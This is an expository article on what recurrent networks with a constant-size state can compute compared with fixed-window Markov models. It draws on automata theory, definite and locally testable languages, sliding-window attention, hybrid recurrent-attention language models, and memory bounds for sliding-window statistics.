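# Recurrent networks and fixed-order Markov models: what a constant-size state can represent

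## Sequences, histories and recurrent networks

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a state, a list of numbers of fixed length, from each step to the next. A fixed-order Markov model computes each output from only the last few elements. Engineers have used both in speech recognition and text prediction, and on some tasks the Markov model does nearly as well. But a recurrent network can compute some functions that a fixed-order Markov model cannot. For example, the network's state can hold the total of everything read so far, which cannot be computed from a window of fixed length. It is harder to say what else a state of constant size can hold and whether trained networks make use of it.

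### One output per step

The model receives inputs $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_T$ in order and gives one output after each. In next-character prediction, for example, a model that has read "the ca" assigns a probability to every character that might follow, then receives the true character as its next input. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) informally defines a language model as a collection of these probability distributions, one for every string that could have come before.

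Labelling speech works the same way. Software cuts a recording into short slices called frames, commonly one every ten milliseconds, and turns each frame into a list of numbers that give the energy in different frequency bands. The model then names the sound or word in progress at each frame. Tang and Glass (2018), in *On Training Recurrent Networks with Truncated Backpropagation Through Time in Speech Recognition*, used 80 numbers per frame and tried three sets of labels: whole words, phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) and subphonetic states, which are parts of phonemes. A speech model can wait for a few more frames before labelling each one, and the extra frames help. A character predictor can't do this, because the next character is what it has to predict.

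In both tasks the right output at step $t$ can depend on anything in $x_1, \dots, x_t$, which is the history at that step. A quotation mark that opened three hundred characters ago still affects how likely a closing one is now. In general, the output is $y_t = F_t(x_1, \dots, x_t)$, with a separate function $F_t$ for every length of history. Nobody can store these functions as tables, because with an alphabet of 26 letters and a space there are about 206 trillion possible histories of length ten, and each further character multiplies that number by 27. Speech has the same problem, since ten seconds of it, at the rates above, come to 1,000 frames and 80,000 numbers.

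Every practical model needs a way to handle a history that keeps growing. It can discard old inputs, as n-gram models of text do when they predict a character from the few just before it. It can compress the history into a fixed-size summary, as a recurrent network does. Or it can keep everything. Transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, do this, and their attention layers compare each new token (a word or piece of a word) with the stored record of all the earlier ones. The machine-learning writer Raschka explains in *hybrid attention* that this record grows with the length of the text, and that the number of comparisons needed to read a prompt grows with the square of its length.

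### The recurrent update

A recurrent network consists of an update and a readout:

$$h_t = s(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad \hat{y}_t = o(h_t).$$

Here $h_t$ is the hidden vector, the network's state after step $t$, and $\hat{y}_t$ is its output. The state starts at $h_0 = 0$. The function $s$ computes the new state from the old state and the new input, and the function $o$ computes the output from the state alone. In the version Tang and Glass use, $o$ multiplies the state by a matrix and applies the softmax function, which turns a list of scores into probabilities that sum to one.

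Cotterell and colleagues give an example small enough to run by hand. The vocabulary has three words of praise ("great", "nice", "good") and three of blame ("awful", "bad", "abysmal"). The state has two entries. Each word of praise adds 1 to the left entry, and each word of blame adds 1 to the right. On the input "great, awful, nice", the state moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0), then (1, 1), then (2, 1). A readout that compares the two entries gives the balance of opinion at any point without going back to the words. The state does not store the words themselves, and it ends at (2, 1) whichever order they came in.

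In that example a person picked the update. In a trained network the update has a fixed form with adjustable weights, and training sets the weights. The simplest common form is the plain or Elman network, after Jeffrey Elman, who introduced it in 1990:

$$h_t = \sigma(U x_t + V h_{t-1}).$$

The matrix $U$ weighs the new input, the matrix $V$ weighs the old state, and $\sigma$ squashes each entry of the sum into the range between 0 and 1. (Some versions add a constant vector inside the brackets or use a different squashing function.)

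The network uses the same $U$ and $V$ at every step. With 80 inputs per frame and a state of 512 entries, $U$ holds 40,960 weights and $V$ holds 262,144, whether the recording lasts a second or an hour. The network can therefore run on sequences longer than any in its training data, though its outputs are not guaranteed to stay correct. Sharing weights also means that it cannot apply a special rule at step 500 unless its state somehow keeps track of time.

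The plain update has a weakness. It recomputes the whole state at each step, and $V$ multiplies the old state in the same way whatever the input happens to be. To remember one fact for three hundred steps, the network must push that fact through $\sigma$ three hundred times and have it come out recognisable. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, in 1997 to make remembering easier. It adds another vector, the cell $c_t$, with its own update:

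$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The vector $g_t$ is candidate new content, and the vectors $f_t$ and $i_t$ are gates with entries between 0 and 1. Cotterell and colleagues compare such gates to soft switches. The network computes all three vectors from the current input and the previous hidden vector. Where $f_t$ is close to 1 and $i_t$ is close to 0, the cell keeps its old entry nearly unchanged. Where both are close to 1, the cell adds the new content to the old. Where $f_t$ is close to 0 and $i_t$ is close to 1, the new content replaces the old. An entry that records an open quotation mark could switch on at the opening mark, stay on for three hundred characters and switch off at the closing mark. Another gate controls how much of the cell passes into the hidden vector $h_t$, from which the network computes its output.

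An LSTM's state is therefore the pair $c_t$ and $h_t$. Engineers also stack recurrent layers, feeding the hidden vectors of one layer to the next as inputs, and the state of the whole network is then the states of all its layers. Tang and Glass used three LSTM layers of 512 units each, so their network carried 3,072 numbers from frame to frame. That is already a heavy compression of the 80,000 numbers in ten seconds of speech, and the compression ratio grows with every further second.

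### Training through time

To train a recurrent network, engineers unroll it, writing out the recurrence step by step so that $h_1$ feeds into $h_2$, $h_2$ into $h_3$ and so on. The result is an ordinary deep network with one layer per time step, and all the layers share the same weights. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for finding how a small change in each weight would change the error, then runs from the last step to the first and adds up the contributions from every copy of a weight. This is called backpropagation through time.

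The procedure has to keep every intermediate state in memory, so people usually truncate it. In speech recognition, they commonly cut the sequence into pieces and train on each piece as if nothing had come before it. Tang and Glass studied the resulting mismatch between training and testing. A network trained on separate 40-frame pieces gets no training signal about anything more than 40 frames back, but at test time it runs over a whole utterance without a break.

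### Finite automata and yes/no questions

Computer scientists had a machine with the same general structure long before neural networks became practical. A light with a single push button is an example. It can be drawn as two circles, marked OFF and ON. At each time step, the machine reads a 1 if someone presses the button and a 0 if nobody does. An arrow labelled 1 runs from each circle to the other, and an arrow labelled 0 runs from each circle back to itself. The light begins in OFF. On the input 1011 it goes to ON, stays ON, goes to OFF and ends in ON.

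This is a finite automaton, which consists of a finite set of states, an alphabet of input symbols, a rule that gives the next state for each state and symbol, a starting state, and a set of accepting states. The automaton accepts a string if it is in an accepting state after reading the last symbol, and its language is the set of strings it accepts. If ON is the accepting state, the language of the light is the set of strings with an odd number of 1s. A language is regular if it is the language of some finite automaton.

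Many languages are not regular. Cotterell and colleagues give an example from English grammar, which allows "The cat the dog barked at likes to cuddle" and, at least in principle, any number of further dogs, provided that each "the dog" has its own "barked at". A machine that checks such sentences must count the dogs, and because the count has no upper limit, no finite set of states is enough.

The automaton closely resembles a recurrent network. Its transition rule corresponds to $s$, and its check for an accepting state to $o$. According to Cotterell and colleagues, the main difference is that a hidden vector of real numbers can take infinitely many values, while an automaton has a fixed number of states. This difference is less clear-cut on a physical computer, which stores each number in finitely many bits.

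One reason to study speech labellers and text predictors through a recogniser, a machine that only accepts or rejects strings, is that the established theory concerns recognisers, as Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024) point out in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks classes of languages, from the regular ones upward, by the power of the recogniser they require, and the complexity classes P and NP are also defined in terms of recognisers. Butoi and colleagues criticise earlier experiments that drew conclusions about the hierarchy from networks trained to turn one string into another. They instead apply a small readout to the hidden vector after the last symbol and accept the string when the resulting probability is at least one half.

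Yes/no questions also allow models to be compared without reference to error rates or data sets. If one kind of model recognises every language that another kind recognises, and at least one more, it is strictly more powerful. Other tasks can be recast as yes/no questions with little loss. For example, a model that attaches one of fifty labels at each step is answering fifty yes/no questions about the history so far, such as whether the label is now number 1, and each question defines the set of strings for which the answer is yes. This approach assumes a finite alphabet, so it fits characters directly, but speech frames must first be rounded to a finite set of values.

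This kind of theory relies heavily on the assumption that strings have no maximum length. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023), a survey of the field, treats this assumption as crucial. If length were bounded, the comparison between models would be uninformative, because a large enough lookup table or a long enough window could recognise any set of strings. The survey also separates expressivity from trainability, because a proof that some setting of the weights recognises a language doesn't show that training would find that setting.

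### From speech recognition back to language models

Tang and Glass described the contrast between windows and states in the terms used here. They called a recurrent network a recursive function with constant-size memory and a function of the last $\kappa$ inputs a $\kappa$-th order Markov function, and they gave the running sum as an example of a function that only the recursive kind can compute. The underlying idea is older, and they noted that it resembles the distinction in signal processing between filters whose response to a single pulse ends after a fixed time and filters whose response can go on indefinitely. Their contribution was to apply the distinction to trained networks, where the answer is not obvious from the architecture. An LSTM with the same weights is limited to a fixed window if its state is reset to zero a set number of frames before each output, but not if the state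 carries on from the start of the recording.

By then transformers were already displacing recurrent networks in language processing, and for some years the question seemed mostly historical. It is relevant again because several large language models from 2025 and 2026 are hybrids, in which most of the layers that pass information along the sequence are recurrent and the rest use attention. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next has 36 layers of a recurrent type called Gated DeltaNet and 12 attention layers, and Raschka reports that the larger Qwen3.5 has the same three-to-one ratio. The comparison models in *M$^2$RNN* (2026) have seven recurrent layers for each attention layer, a ratio the paper describes as common practice in production.

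The largest example is Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The Chinese company Moonshot announced on its Kimi site in July 2026 that the model builds on a recurrent layer named Kimi Delta Attention. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, 69 of the model's 93 text layers are of this type. K3.1 Pro, whose weights followed in November, keeps all 69. Fixed-size states are now common enough in open-weight models that Rasymas (2026), in *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models*, worked out how to transfer them between models in the middle of a conversation.

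These layers are closely related to the LSTM. A Gated DeltaNet layer keeps a small matrix as its state. One gate sets how fast the old contents decay, and another sets how strongly new content is added. The matrix stays the same size however long the text becomes, so the layer cannot store every earlier token separately. Raschka explains that designers keep the remaining attention layers so that the model can still go back to individual tokens.

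## Functions that depend on a fixed window of past inputs

A fixed-window function of order $\kappa$ computes each output from the last $\kappa$ inputs, the current one included:

$$y_t = f(x_{t-\kappa+1}, \dots, x_t).$$

Both $\kappa$ and $f$ stay the same at every step, however long the sequence is. Near the start, the window extends back past the first input, so model builders pad the sequence. Tang and Glass pad with zeros, and text models usually use a dummy start symbol. The definition sets no upper limit on $\kappa$, so a function of the last million inputs belongs to the class, as long as it never depends on earlier inputs in any sequence.

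### A test for membership

If two histories of length at least $\kappa$ end in the same $\kappa$ inputs, $f$ returns the same output after both. A window of length $\kappa$ is therefore not enough if the task requires different outputs after two such histories. If no pair of histories conflicts in this way, a window of length $\kappa$ is enough, because all histories ending in a given window require the same output, and $f$ can return it. Showing that no fixed window is enough requires a conflicting pair for every $\kappa$.

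With the alphabet {a, b}, testing whether the last symbol was a is a function of order 1. Testing whether the last two symbols were ab is a function of order 2. The last symbol alone isn't enough, because ab and bb both end in b but only ab should return yes.

The function "an a has ever occurred" has no order, because no fixed window of past inputs determines it. For any window length $\kappa$, an a followed by $\kappa$ b's and a b followed by $\kappa$ b's have the same last $\kappa$ symbols, but only the first history contains an a. The same pair shows that "the first symbol was a" has no order, and neither do the running sum and parity, with 1 for a and 0 for b. Whether the number of steps so far is even also has no order, since the last $\kappa$ symbols are the same after $\kappa$ a's and $\kappa + 1$ a's. "An a has occurred in the last hundred steps" does depend only on a fixed window,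 with $\kappa = 100$.

Linguists arrived at the same test for functions that rewrite one string as another. Chandlee, Eyraud and Heinz, in *Learning Strictly Local Subsequential Functions* (2014), call a function input strictly local if, for some $k$, any two inputs that end in the same $k-1$ symbols get the same further output for every continuation. The window has $k$ symbols because it also includes the next one. One of their counterexamples copies its input until the first a, then rewrites every later b as a. For any $k$, the inputs a and b, each followed by $k-1$ c's, end in the same $k-1$ symbols, but a b that comes next is output as a in the first case and as b in the second.

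Functions that depend on a fixed window of inputs can describe many sound rules of human languages, such as a rule that turns t into d between two vowels. That rule needs a window of three sounds, and the output has to wait for the second vowel. *An Algebraic Characterization of Total Input Strictly Local Functions* (Lambert and Heinz, 2023) cites a finding that 95 percent of the maps in P-Base, a database of such patterns, are functions of this kind.

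### Tables, convolutions and sliding-window attention

The oldest model of this kind is the n-gram table. An n-gram model predicts the next symbol from the $n-1$ symbols before it, so its order is $\kappa = n-1$. The table has one row for each possible context and one column for each possible next symbol, so an alphabet of $A$ symbols gives $A^\kappa$ rows. With two symbols, a window of three gives 8 rows and a window of ten gives 1,024. With 26 letters and a space, a window of five gives more than 14 million. Each row holds $A$ probabilities, for a total of $A^n$, the figure given in D2L's textbook chapter *Recurrent Neural Networks*.

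Modellers fill the table by counting. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *N-gram Language Models*, use 9,332 sentences that people addressed to a restaurant guide in Berkeley. The word "i" occurs 2,533 times and "want" follows it 827 times, so the table gives "want" a probability of 0.33 after "i". The vocabulary has 1,446 words, which makes about 2.1 million cells for pairs and 3 billion for triples, and most of these cells stay empty. Even in a sample table of pair counts for eight words chosen because they go together, half of the 64 cells are zero.

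A table can represent any function of a given order, but its size grows exponentially with that order. Neural networks with a fixed window need far fewer parameters but represent fewer functions. In a convolutional network, each layer applies the same small set of weights to a few neighbouring outputs of the layer below. If every layer spans three positions, the output depends on three inputs after one layer, five after two and seven after three. Time-delay networks, common in speech recognition, work in the same way and often skip positions to cover a longer window. Tang and Glass used them as their example of a Markov function, and their ten-layer version covered 48 frames.

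Attention layers can have windows too. An attention layer computes a weighted average over positions. Sliding-window attention restricts the average to the last $w$ positions, as in the formula that Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (2026), in *Sliding-window beats linear attention*, give:

$$z_t = \frac{\sum_{i=\max(1,\,t-w+1)}^{t} \exp(q_t k_i^\top/\sqrt{d})\, v_i}{\sum_{i=\max(1,\,t-w+1)}^{t} \exp(q_t k_i^\top/\sqrt{d})}.$$

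The layer computes a query $q_t$ from the vector at position $t$, and a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ from the vector at position $i$. The query and key have dimension $d$. The better the query matches a key, the more weight the corresponding value receives.

A stack of such layers has a longer window than any one of them. The oldest vector in a layer's window already depends on the $w-1$ positions before it, so each layer extends the window by $w-1$ positions. *LT2* (2026) proves by induction that the output after $T$ passes through a layer with window $w$ depends on at most $T(w-1)+1$ inputs. The output of three layers with a window of four therefore depends on ten inputs. The language model Mistral 7B has 32 layers, all with a window of 4,096 tokens, so its order is 131,041.

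In *Thinking Outside the Box*, DeLise and Cromelin (2026) tested whether five trained language models use information from beyond the window they can access directly. They placed a secret code in a text, added filler and had the model pick the code from four candidates. Each layer had direct access to about 512 positions. When they recomputed everything from the last 512 tokens, with the code just outside, the models averaged 24.4 percent, which is about chance. When they instead kept the keys and values computed earlier, Mistral 7B picked the right code 97 percent of the time, even though the code's own entry was out of reach. Meta's Muse Glimmer reached 100 percent, Llama 3.1 8B 82 percent, and two small Qwen models 47 and 32 percent. In the stronger models, the vectors of later tokens had picked up information about the code while it was still in range.

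DeLise and Cromelin liken this relay to a recurrent computation, but by their own formula its reach is finite. Each hop from an earlier token to a later one also moves up one layer, so the hops end at the top layer. A recurrent layer passes its state to itself, so the number of hops has no limit.

Small additions can make a model's output depend on inputs outside a fixed window. Muse Glimmer normally follows every three sliding-window layers with one layer of full attention, and a single full-attention layer can reach the whole history. (For the test, DeLise and Cromelin cut its window in every layer.) Transformers also tend to give heavy attention to the first few tokens, and their output degrades badly once those tokens leave the window. The usual remedy, which Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues adopt, keeps the first four tokens visible throughout. A model with these "attention sinks"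 can compute whether the first symbol was "a", but not whether an "a" has ever occurred, because the only "a" may fall between the first four tokens and the window.

### Contexts of variable length

Most rows of a large n-gram table are redundant because a shorter context would give the same prediction. A variable-order Markov model uses a long context only where it improves the prediction. Jorma Rissanen introduced the idea in 1983 for data compression. The model stores its contexts in a prediction suffix tree and reads backwards from the newest symbol until the symbols it has read match a stored context.

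Suppose the sequence aaabc repeats forever. If the newest symbol is b, the next is c, and if the newest is c, the next is a. If the newest symbol is a, the model has to read further back. After ca or caa the next symbol is a, and after aaa it is b. A context tree for this sequence has five contexts, while a full table of order three has 27.

The tree is still a fixed-window function of order three, because its longest context has three symbols and the last three symbols therefore always determine the prediction. Copying the entry for b into all nine rows of the full table whose context ends in b would give the same predictions. A tree of depth $D$ is a function of order at most $D$, but how much of the window the prediction depends on varies from step to step.

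This argument fails if the tree's depth has no limit. For example, over the alphabet a, b, c, a tree that determines whether the most recent symbol other than b was a needs infinitely many contexts (a, ab, abb, abbb and so on). The membership test gives the same result, since either an a or a c may come before any number of b's. The limit can be very large, however. Jurafsky and Martin describe the infini-gram project, which looks up contexts of any length in a corpus of five trillion tokens. A model that always used the longest matching context would still have a fixed order, because no match can be longer than the corpus.

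### Definite languages

Early automata theorists called the yes/no functions in this class definite languages. A language is definite if, for some $\kappa$, the last $\kappa$ symbols of a string determine whether it belongs. For example, "ends in a" and "ends in ab" are definite, but "starts with a" is not.

An automaton for a definite language can use the string of recent symbols as its state. Chandlee and colleagues build their machines this way. The machine starts with the empty string, appends each symbol it reads, and drops the oldest if the string would exceed the window. For "ends in ab", this gives seven states (the empty string, two strings of one symbol and four of two). Merging states that behave alike leaves three: "the last symbol was a", "ab has just occurred" and "neither".

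A regular language is definite exactly when no non-empty string permutes a set of two or more states in the language's smallest automaton. A string permutes a set of states if reading it maps the set one-to-one onto itself. Li and Cotterell (2026) state this criterion in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* and trace it to work by Perles, Rabin and Shamir in 1963.

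If a nonempty string $w$ permutes a set of two or more states in the smallest automaton for a function, no fixed window of past inputs is enough to compute that function. Two histories that lead to different states in the set still lead to different states after $w$ is read $n$ times, even though the last $n$ symbols are then the same. In the smallest automaton, any two different states give different outputs after some continuation, so a window of length $n$ is too short for every $n$.

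Suppose that no string permutes such a set, and that the automaton has $N$ states. If it runs on the same string from two different states, the two runs can't occupy the same pair of states twice before they merge, because the symbols in between would permute that pair. There are $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, so the runs merge within that many symbols. The answer therefore depends only on the last $N(N-1)/2$ symbols.

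In the three-state automaton for "ends in ab", any given two-symbol string leads to the same state from every starting state. The automaton for "an a has ever occurred" has two states, and reading b leaves both unchanged, which counts as a permutation. In the push-button light, a press swaps ON and OFF.

Li and Cotterell then prove that a transformer with fixed-precision numbers recognises only definite languages if all its attention is local, meaning that each token attends only to the $k$ tokens before it. Such transformers can recognise every definite language even with $k = 1$, given enough layers. Each layer reaches one symbol further back, so $L$ layers cover the last $L$ symbols. Checking whether a string ends in ab, for example, requires only the last two.

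Widening the attention window can reduce the set of languages a transformer can recognize. Without position information, attention over two or more tokens can't distinguish which of them came last. In ababab and abababa, every full window of two contains one a and one b, so no such transformer can separate the strings that end in a from the rest. Adding position information that singles out the previous token makes the lost languages recognizable again.

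Li and Cotterell's experiments fit the theory. They trained small transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on lengths from 41 to 500. Without position information, purely local models with $k = 1$ generalised perfectly up to length 500 on "ends in a" and "ends in ab", but failed to generalise on the six other languages. Models with $k = 2$ or $4$ failed on the two definite languages as well, but succeeded on them with rotary encodings, a common way of supplying positions. Purely global models, by contrast, handled "starts with a" and failed on "ends in a".

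### Locally testable languages

Some languages can be recognized by checking only short stretches of a string but still fall outside the class. A scanner can slide a window of $k$ symbols along the whole string, with a marker at each end of the string, and accept if every window passes the same check. *Sublinear-Time Language Recognition and Decision by One-Dimensional Cellular Automata* (2019) describes such scanners as memoryless and uses them to introduce the strictly locally testable languages. One of these, with $k = 2$, is the language of strings that never contain "ab".

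Li and Cotterell define the wider class of locally testable languages. A language is in this class if, for some $m$, whether a string belongs to the language depends only on the string's first $m-1$ symbols, its last $m-1$ symbols, and which stretches of $m$ symbols occur in it. Examples are the set of strings that contain "ab" and the set of strings that start with "a".

A fixed-window function computes its answer from the final window alone. The scanner doesn't store earlier symbols either, but its answer depends on every window it has read, so that answer has to be stored along the way. For example, once ab has occurred, "no ab anywhere" stays false however many c's follow. Lambert and Heinz prove that this language is not definite. Their algebraic criterion requires that any string that has the same effect read once or twice also erases the effect of whatever came before it. The string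 b fails because a second b changes nothing, but an a before the first b creates ab.

*On the Generative Capacity of Contextual Grammars* (2022) proves that every definite language is strictly locally testable, since a scanner can accept every stretch of symbols except the forbidden endings. The converse is false, because the language of strings that never contain "ab" is strictly locally testable but not definite. Recognizing a locally testable language requires only a fixed amount of memory, such as one bit for each possible stretch of $m$ symbols to record whether it has occurred.

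Not every regular language is locally testable, either. One counterexample is the set of strings over the alphabet $\{a, b, c\}$ in which an $a$ occurs somewhere before a $b$. For any $m$, the strings $c^m a c^m b c^m$ and $c^m b c^m a c^m$ contain the same substrings of length $m$ and begin and end with the same $m$ symbols, but only the first belongs to the language.

Lambert and Heinz show that fixed-window functions share the algebra of the definite languages. Linguists call these functions "input strictly local", which can be confusing because it suggests the strictly locally testable languages instead.

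### What "Markov" refers to

In n-gram modelling, the Markov assumption is about the observed symbols. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of predicting the word after "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully". A bigram model replaces the probability of "blue" given that whole history with its probability given only "beautifully". The order is the number of past observations the model uses, as in a fixed-window function. In a variable-order model this number changes from step to step, but the model still depends on a fixed window if the number has an upper limit.

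People also call a recurrent network Markov in its state, meaning that the new state $h_t = s(h_{t-1}, x_t)$ depends only on the previous state and the current input. Every recurrent network has this property by construction, and so does every finite automaton. The property doesn't restrict how the output depends on the inputs because, as D2L points out, a hidden state could store all the inputs so far, and any function of the history could then be computed from that state.

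The same holds for very small states. For "an a has ever occurred", one bit is enough. Set $h_t = 1$ if $x_t$ is a, and otherwise $h_t = h_{t-1}$. The state is Markov, and the function has no fixed order in the inputs. To see where the older inputs enter, substitute the update into itself:

$$h_t = s(h_{t-1}, x_t) = s(s(h_{t-2}, x_{t-1}), x_t) = \cdots$$

Unrolling the recurrence for $\kappa$ steps gives $h_t$ as a function of the last $\kappa$ inputs and $h_{t-\kappa}$, which can depend on every earlier input. The network is a fixed-window function of order $\kappa$ only if $h_{t-\kappa}$ never affects the output.

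The same point applies to languages. *From Regular to Strictly Locally Testable Languages* (2011) states the classical theorem that every regular language is a relabelled version of a local language, which a scanner can check two symbols at a time, and notes that people often credit the theorem to Medvedev. The local version has the automaton's state written beside each symbol. For "an a has ever occurred", the state is 0 before the first a and 1 from then on, so the string bbab becomes b0, b0, a1, b1. A scanner can check from neighbouring pairs that the number changes only at an a. Without the numbers, checking two symbols at a time is no longer enough.

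Whether a window covers inputs or outputs affects which functions a model can compute. Chandlee and colleagues describe a function that writes b until the first a arrives and writes a from then on. No fixed window over the inputs can compute it. The current input and the previous output are enough, however, because the previous output is a exactly when an a has already occurred. A model that reads its own previous output therefore has a state.

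## Functions computed by updating a constant-size state

A recursive function computes each output from a memory that it updates once per input:

$$y_t = f(m_t), \qquad m_t = g(m_{t-1}, x_t).$$

$f$ and $g$ can be any functions, but they stay the same at every step, and the memory starts at a fixed value $m_0$. Tang and Glass call the memory constant-size if the size of $m_t$ does not depend on $t$. Without this condition, the definition would not rule out any function, because the memory could keep every input. In a recurrent network, $m_t$ is the hidden vector, $g$ is the update $s$ and $f$ is the readout $o$.

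### Why the recursive class is strictly larger

Tang and Glass state that the recursive functions with constant-size memory include all fixed-window functions and some others. Both parts of this claim have short proofs.

Any function of the last $\kappa$ inputs is recursive with constant-size memory. As in the automata for definite languages, the memory can be a buffer of recent inputs. With $\kappa = 3$, the buffer (4, 1, 5) becomes (1, 5, 9) when a 9 arrives. The initial memory $m_0$ holds $\kappa$ padding symbols, so the buffer has $\kappa$ entries at every step. The readout applies the function to the buffer.

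The other half needs one recursive function that has no order. The running sum $y_t = x_1 + \dots + x_t$ is recursive, with $m_0 = 0$, $m_t = m_{t-1} + x_t$ and $y_t = m_t$. To show that it has no order, take any $\kappa$ and apply the earlier membership test to two histories of length $\kappa + 1$:

$$A = (1, 0, 0, \dots, 0), \qquad B = (0, 0, 0, \dots, 0).$$

The sequences $A$ and $B$ differ only in the first input, which lies one position outside the window, so any function of the last $\kappa$ inputs gives the same output after both. But the sum is 1 after $A$ and 0 after $B$, so no function of a fixed number of recent inputs can compute it.

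Giving the window function the step number as an extra input would not help, because $A$ and $B$ have the same length. A window function can't approximate the running sum either. If we replace the 1 in $A$ with a large number $M$, the function still returns the same value after both histories, so it is wrong by at least $M/2$ after one of them.

### The state that common functions need

Each function below needs only a small state, and none has a fixed order. The arrow means the update replaces the old memory with the expression on its right.

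| Function of the history | Update | Output | Smallest state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running sum | $m \leftarrow m + x$ | $m$ | one number |
| Running mean | $(s, n) \leftarrow (s + x,\ n + 1)$ | $s/n$ | two numbers |
| Running maximum | $m \leftarrow \max(m, x)$ | $m$ | one number |
| Parity | $m \leftarrow 1 - m$ if $x = 1$, otherwise $m$ | $m$ | one bit |
| Has an a occurred? | $m \leftarrow 1$ if $x$ is a, otherwise $m$ | $m$ | one bit |
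| Last symbol other than b (alphabet a, b, c) | $m \leftarrow x$ if $x$ is not b, otherwise $m$ | $m$ | three values (a, c, none yet) |
| Exponentially weighted average | $m \leftarrow (1-\lambda)m + \lambda x$ | $m$ | one number |

The running mean shows that a state sometimes has to hold more than the output. Suppose the state held only the mean so far. The mean is 1 after both the history (1) and the history (1, 1). If the next input is 0, the new mean should be 1/2 after the first history and 2/3 after the second, but a state that is the same in both cases can't produce both answers. In general, a new input $x$ moves a mean $\mu$ of $n$ inputs by $(x - \mu)/(n+1)$, which depends on $n$, so the state needs the count as well as the sum or the mean.

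The maximum of whole numbers from 1 to 10 has only ten possible values, so four bits are enough to store it. The update that tracks the last symbol other than b either keeps the stored symbol or replaces it, as an LSTM's gates do when they are fully open or fully closed. Parity also has a linear update, though not every linear recurrent network can compute it.

Unrolling the update for the exponentially weighted average, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, gives

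$$m_t = \lambda x_t + \lambda(1-\lambda)x_{t-1} + \lambda(1-\lambda)^2 x_{t-2} + \cdots$$

Datar, Gionis and colleagues (2002), in *Maintaining Stream Statistics over Sliding Windows*, mention such "aged aggregates" as a common way to discount stale telecommunications data. Every past input keeps some weight, so the function has no finite order. The output is $\lambda(1-\lambda)^\kappa$ after history $A$ and 0 after history $B$, so the difference shrinks as $\kappa$ grows. If all inputs lie between 0 and 1, everything older than the last $\kappa$ inputs contributes at most $(1-\lambda)^\kappa$ to the output. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a window of 50, this bound is about 0.005. A long enough window can therefore approximate this function to any accuracy, which is impossible for the running sum.

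### Finite and infinite impulse responses

The filters to which Tang and Glass compare their two classes differ in how they respond to an impulse, which is a single 1 followed by zeros. A finite impulse response filter computes a weighted sum of the last $\kappa$ inputs:

$$y_t = b_0 x_t + b_1 x_{t-1} + \dots + b_{\kappa-1} x_{t-\kappa+1}.$$

A finite impulse response filter responds to the impulse with $b_0, b_1, \dots, b_{\kappa-1}$, and then zeros. An infinite impulse response filter also feeds its own past output back in, as in $y_t = a\,y_{t-1} + b\,x_t$. Its response is $b, ab, a^2b$ and so on. With $a = b = 1$ this filter is the running sum, and its response stays at 1 forever. With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$ it is the exponentially weighted average above, and its response falls from 0.1 to 0.09 to 0.081 but never reaches zero. Engineers often prefer feedback filters because they can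 separate frequencies sharply with fewer coefficients.

The parallel is exact only for linear functions, whose response to an impulse determines their response to every other input. The nonlinear function "at least two 1s have occurred" outputs zero at every step when the input contains a single 1. Yet it has no fixed order, because for every $\kappa$ its output after a 1, $\kappa$ zeros and another 1 differs from its output after $\kappa + 1$ zeros and a 1.

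Feedback also doesn't guarantee an infinite response. The sum of the last $\kappa$ inputs satisfies

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + x_t - x_{t-\kappa},$$

which uses the previous output. Its response to an impulse is 1 for $\kappa$ steps and then exactly zero, because the last term subtracts the 1 again.

### The sum of the last κ inputs

This sliding sum is a fixed-window function by definition, unlike the full running sum, but it requires a buffer, while the running sum requires only one number. To update the sliding sum, the model must subtract $x_{t-\kappa}$, the input that has just left the window, so it must have stored that input. Datar and colleagues explain that a simple counter fails for a stream of 0s and 1s because an old element expires at every step and the counter has no record of whether that element was a 0 or a 1.

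Any update rule for the sliding sum needs the buffer. For example, with a window of four, the sum is 2 whether the last four inputs were 1100 or 0110. After two more inputs of 0, the windows are 0000 and 1000, and the sums are 0 and 1. If the state were the same after 1100 and 0110, it would still be the same after the two zeros, so it would give the wrong sum in at least one case.

The argument works for any two different windows of $\kappa$ bits. Consider the newest position where they differ. Once enough zeros have arrived to push out everything older, the windows differ only at that position, so their sums differ by 1. All $2^\kappa$ windows therefore need different memory states, which takes $\kappa$ bits. Ben Basat, Einziger and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient Summing over Sliding Windows*, derive this result from a more general bound on approximate counting and conclude that storing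 the whole window is optimal for exact counts.

A function from a smaller class can still need more memory. Over a stream of a million bits, 20 bits are enough to count all the 1s so far, while an exact count over a sliding window of half a million needs 500,000 bits. The sliding count has to drop each input exactly $\kappa$ steps after it arrives, so the model must store the input until then, whereas the running count never drops an input.

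The maximum over a window also needs more memory than the running maximum. Datar and colleagues prove a lower bound for the minimum over a window by counting arrangements, and the argument for the maximum is similar. Suppose the inputs in the window never increase from oldest to newest, and every later input is the lowest possible value. The maximum at each step is then the oldest input that remains, so the outputs reproduce the whole window, and any two different windows of this kind require different states. With ten possible values and a window of 20 inputs, there are 10,015,005 such windows, so the state needs at least 24 bits, compared with four for the running maximum.

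Approximate answers can take much less memory. Datar and colleagues estimate the number of 1s in the last $N$ bits to within a factor of $1 + \varepsilon$, using memory proportional to $\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\log^2 N$. Their algorithm groups the 1s into buckets and stores the number of 1s in each bucket and the arrival time of the newest. It deletes a bucket when its newest 1 leaves the window. Only the oldest bucket can contain 1s that have left the window, so the algorithm counts half of that bucket and all of the others. The bucket sizes are powers of two, with several buckets of each size, which keeps the oldest bucket small compared with the total.

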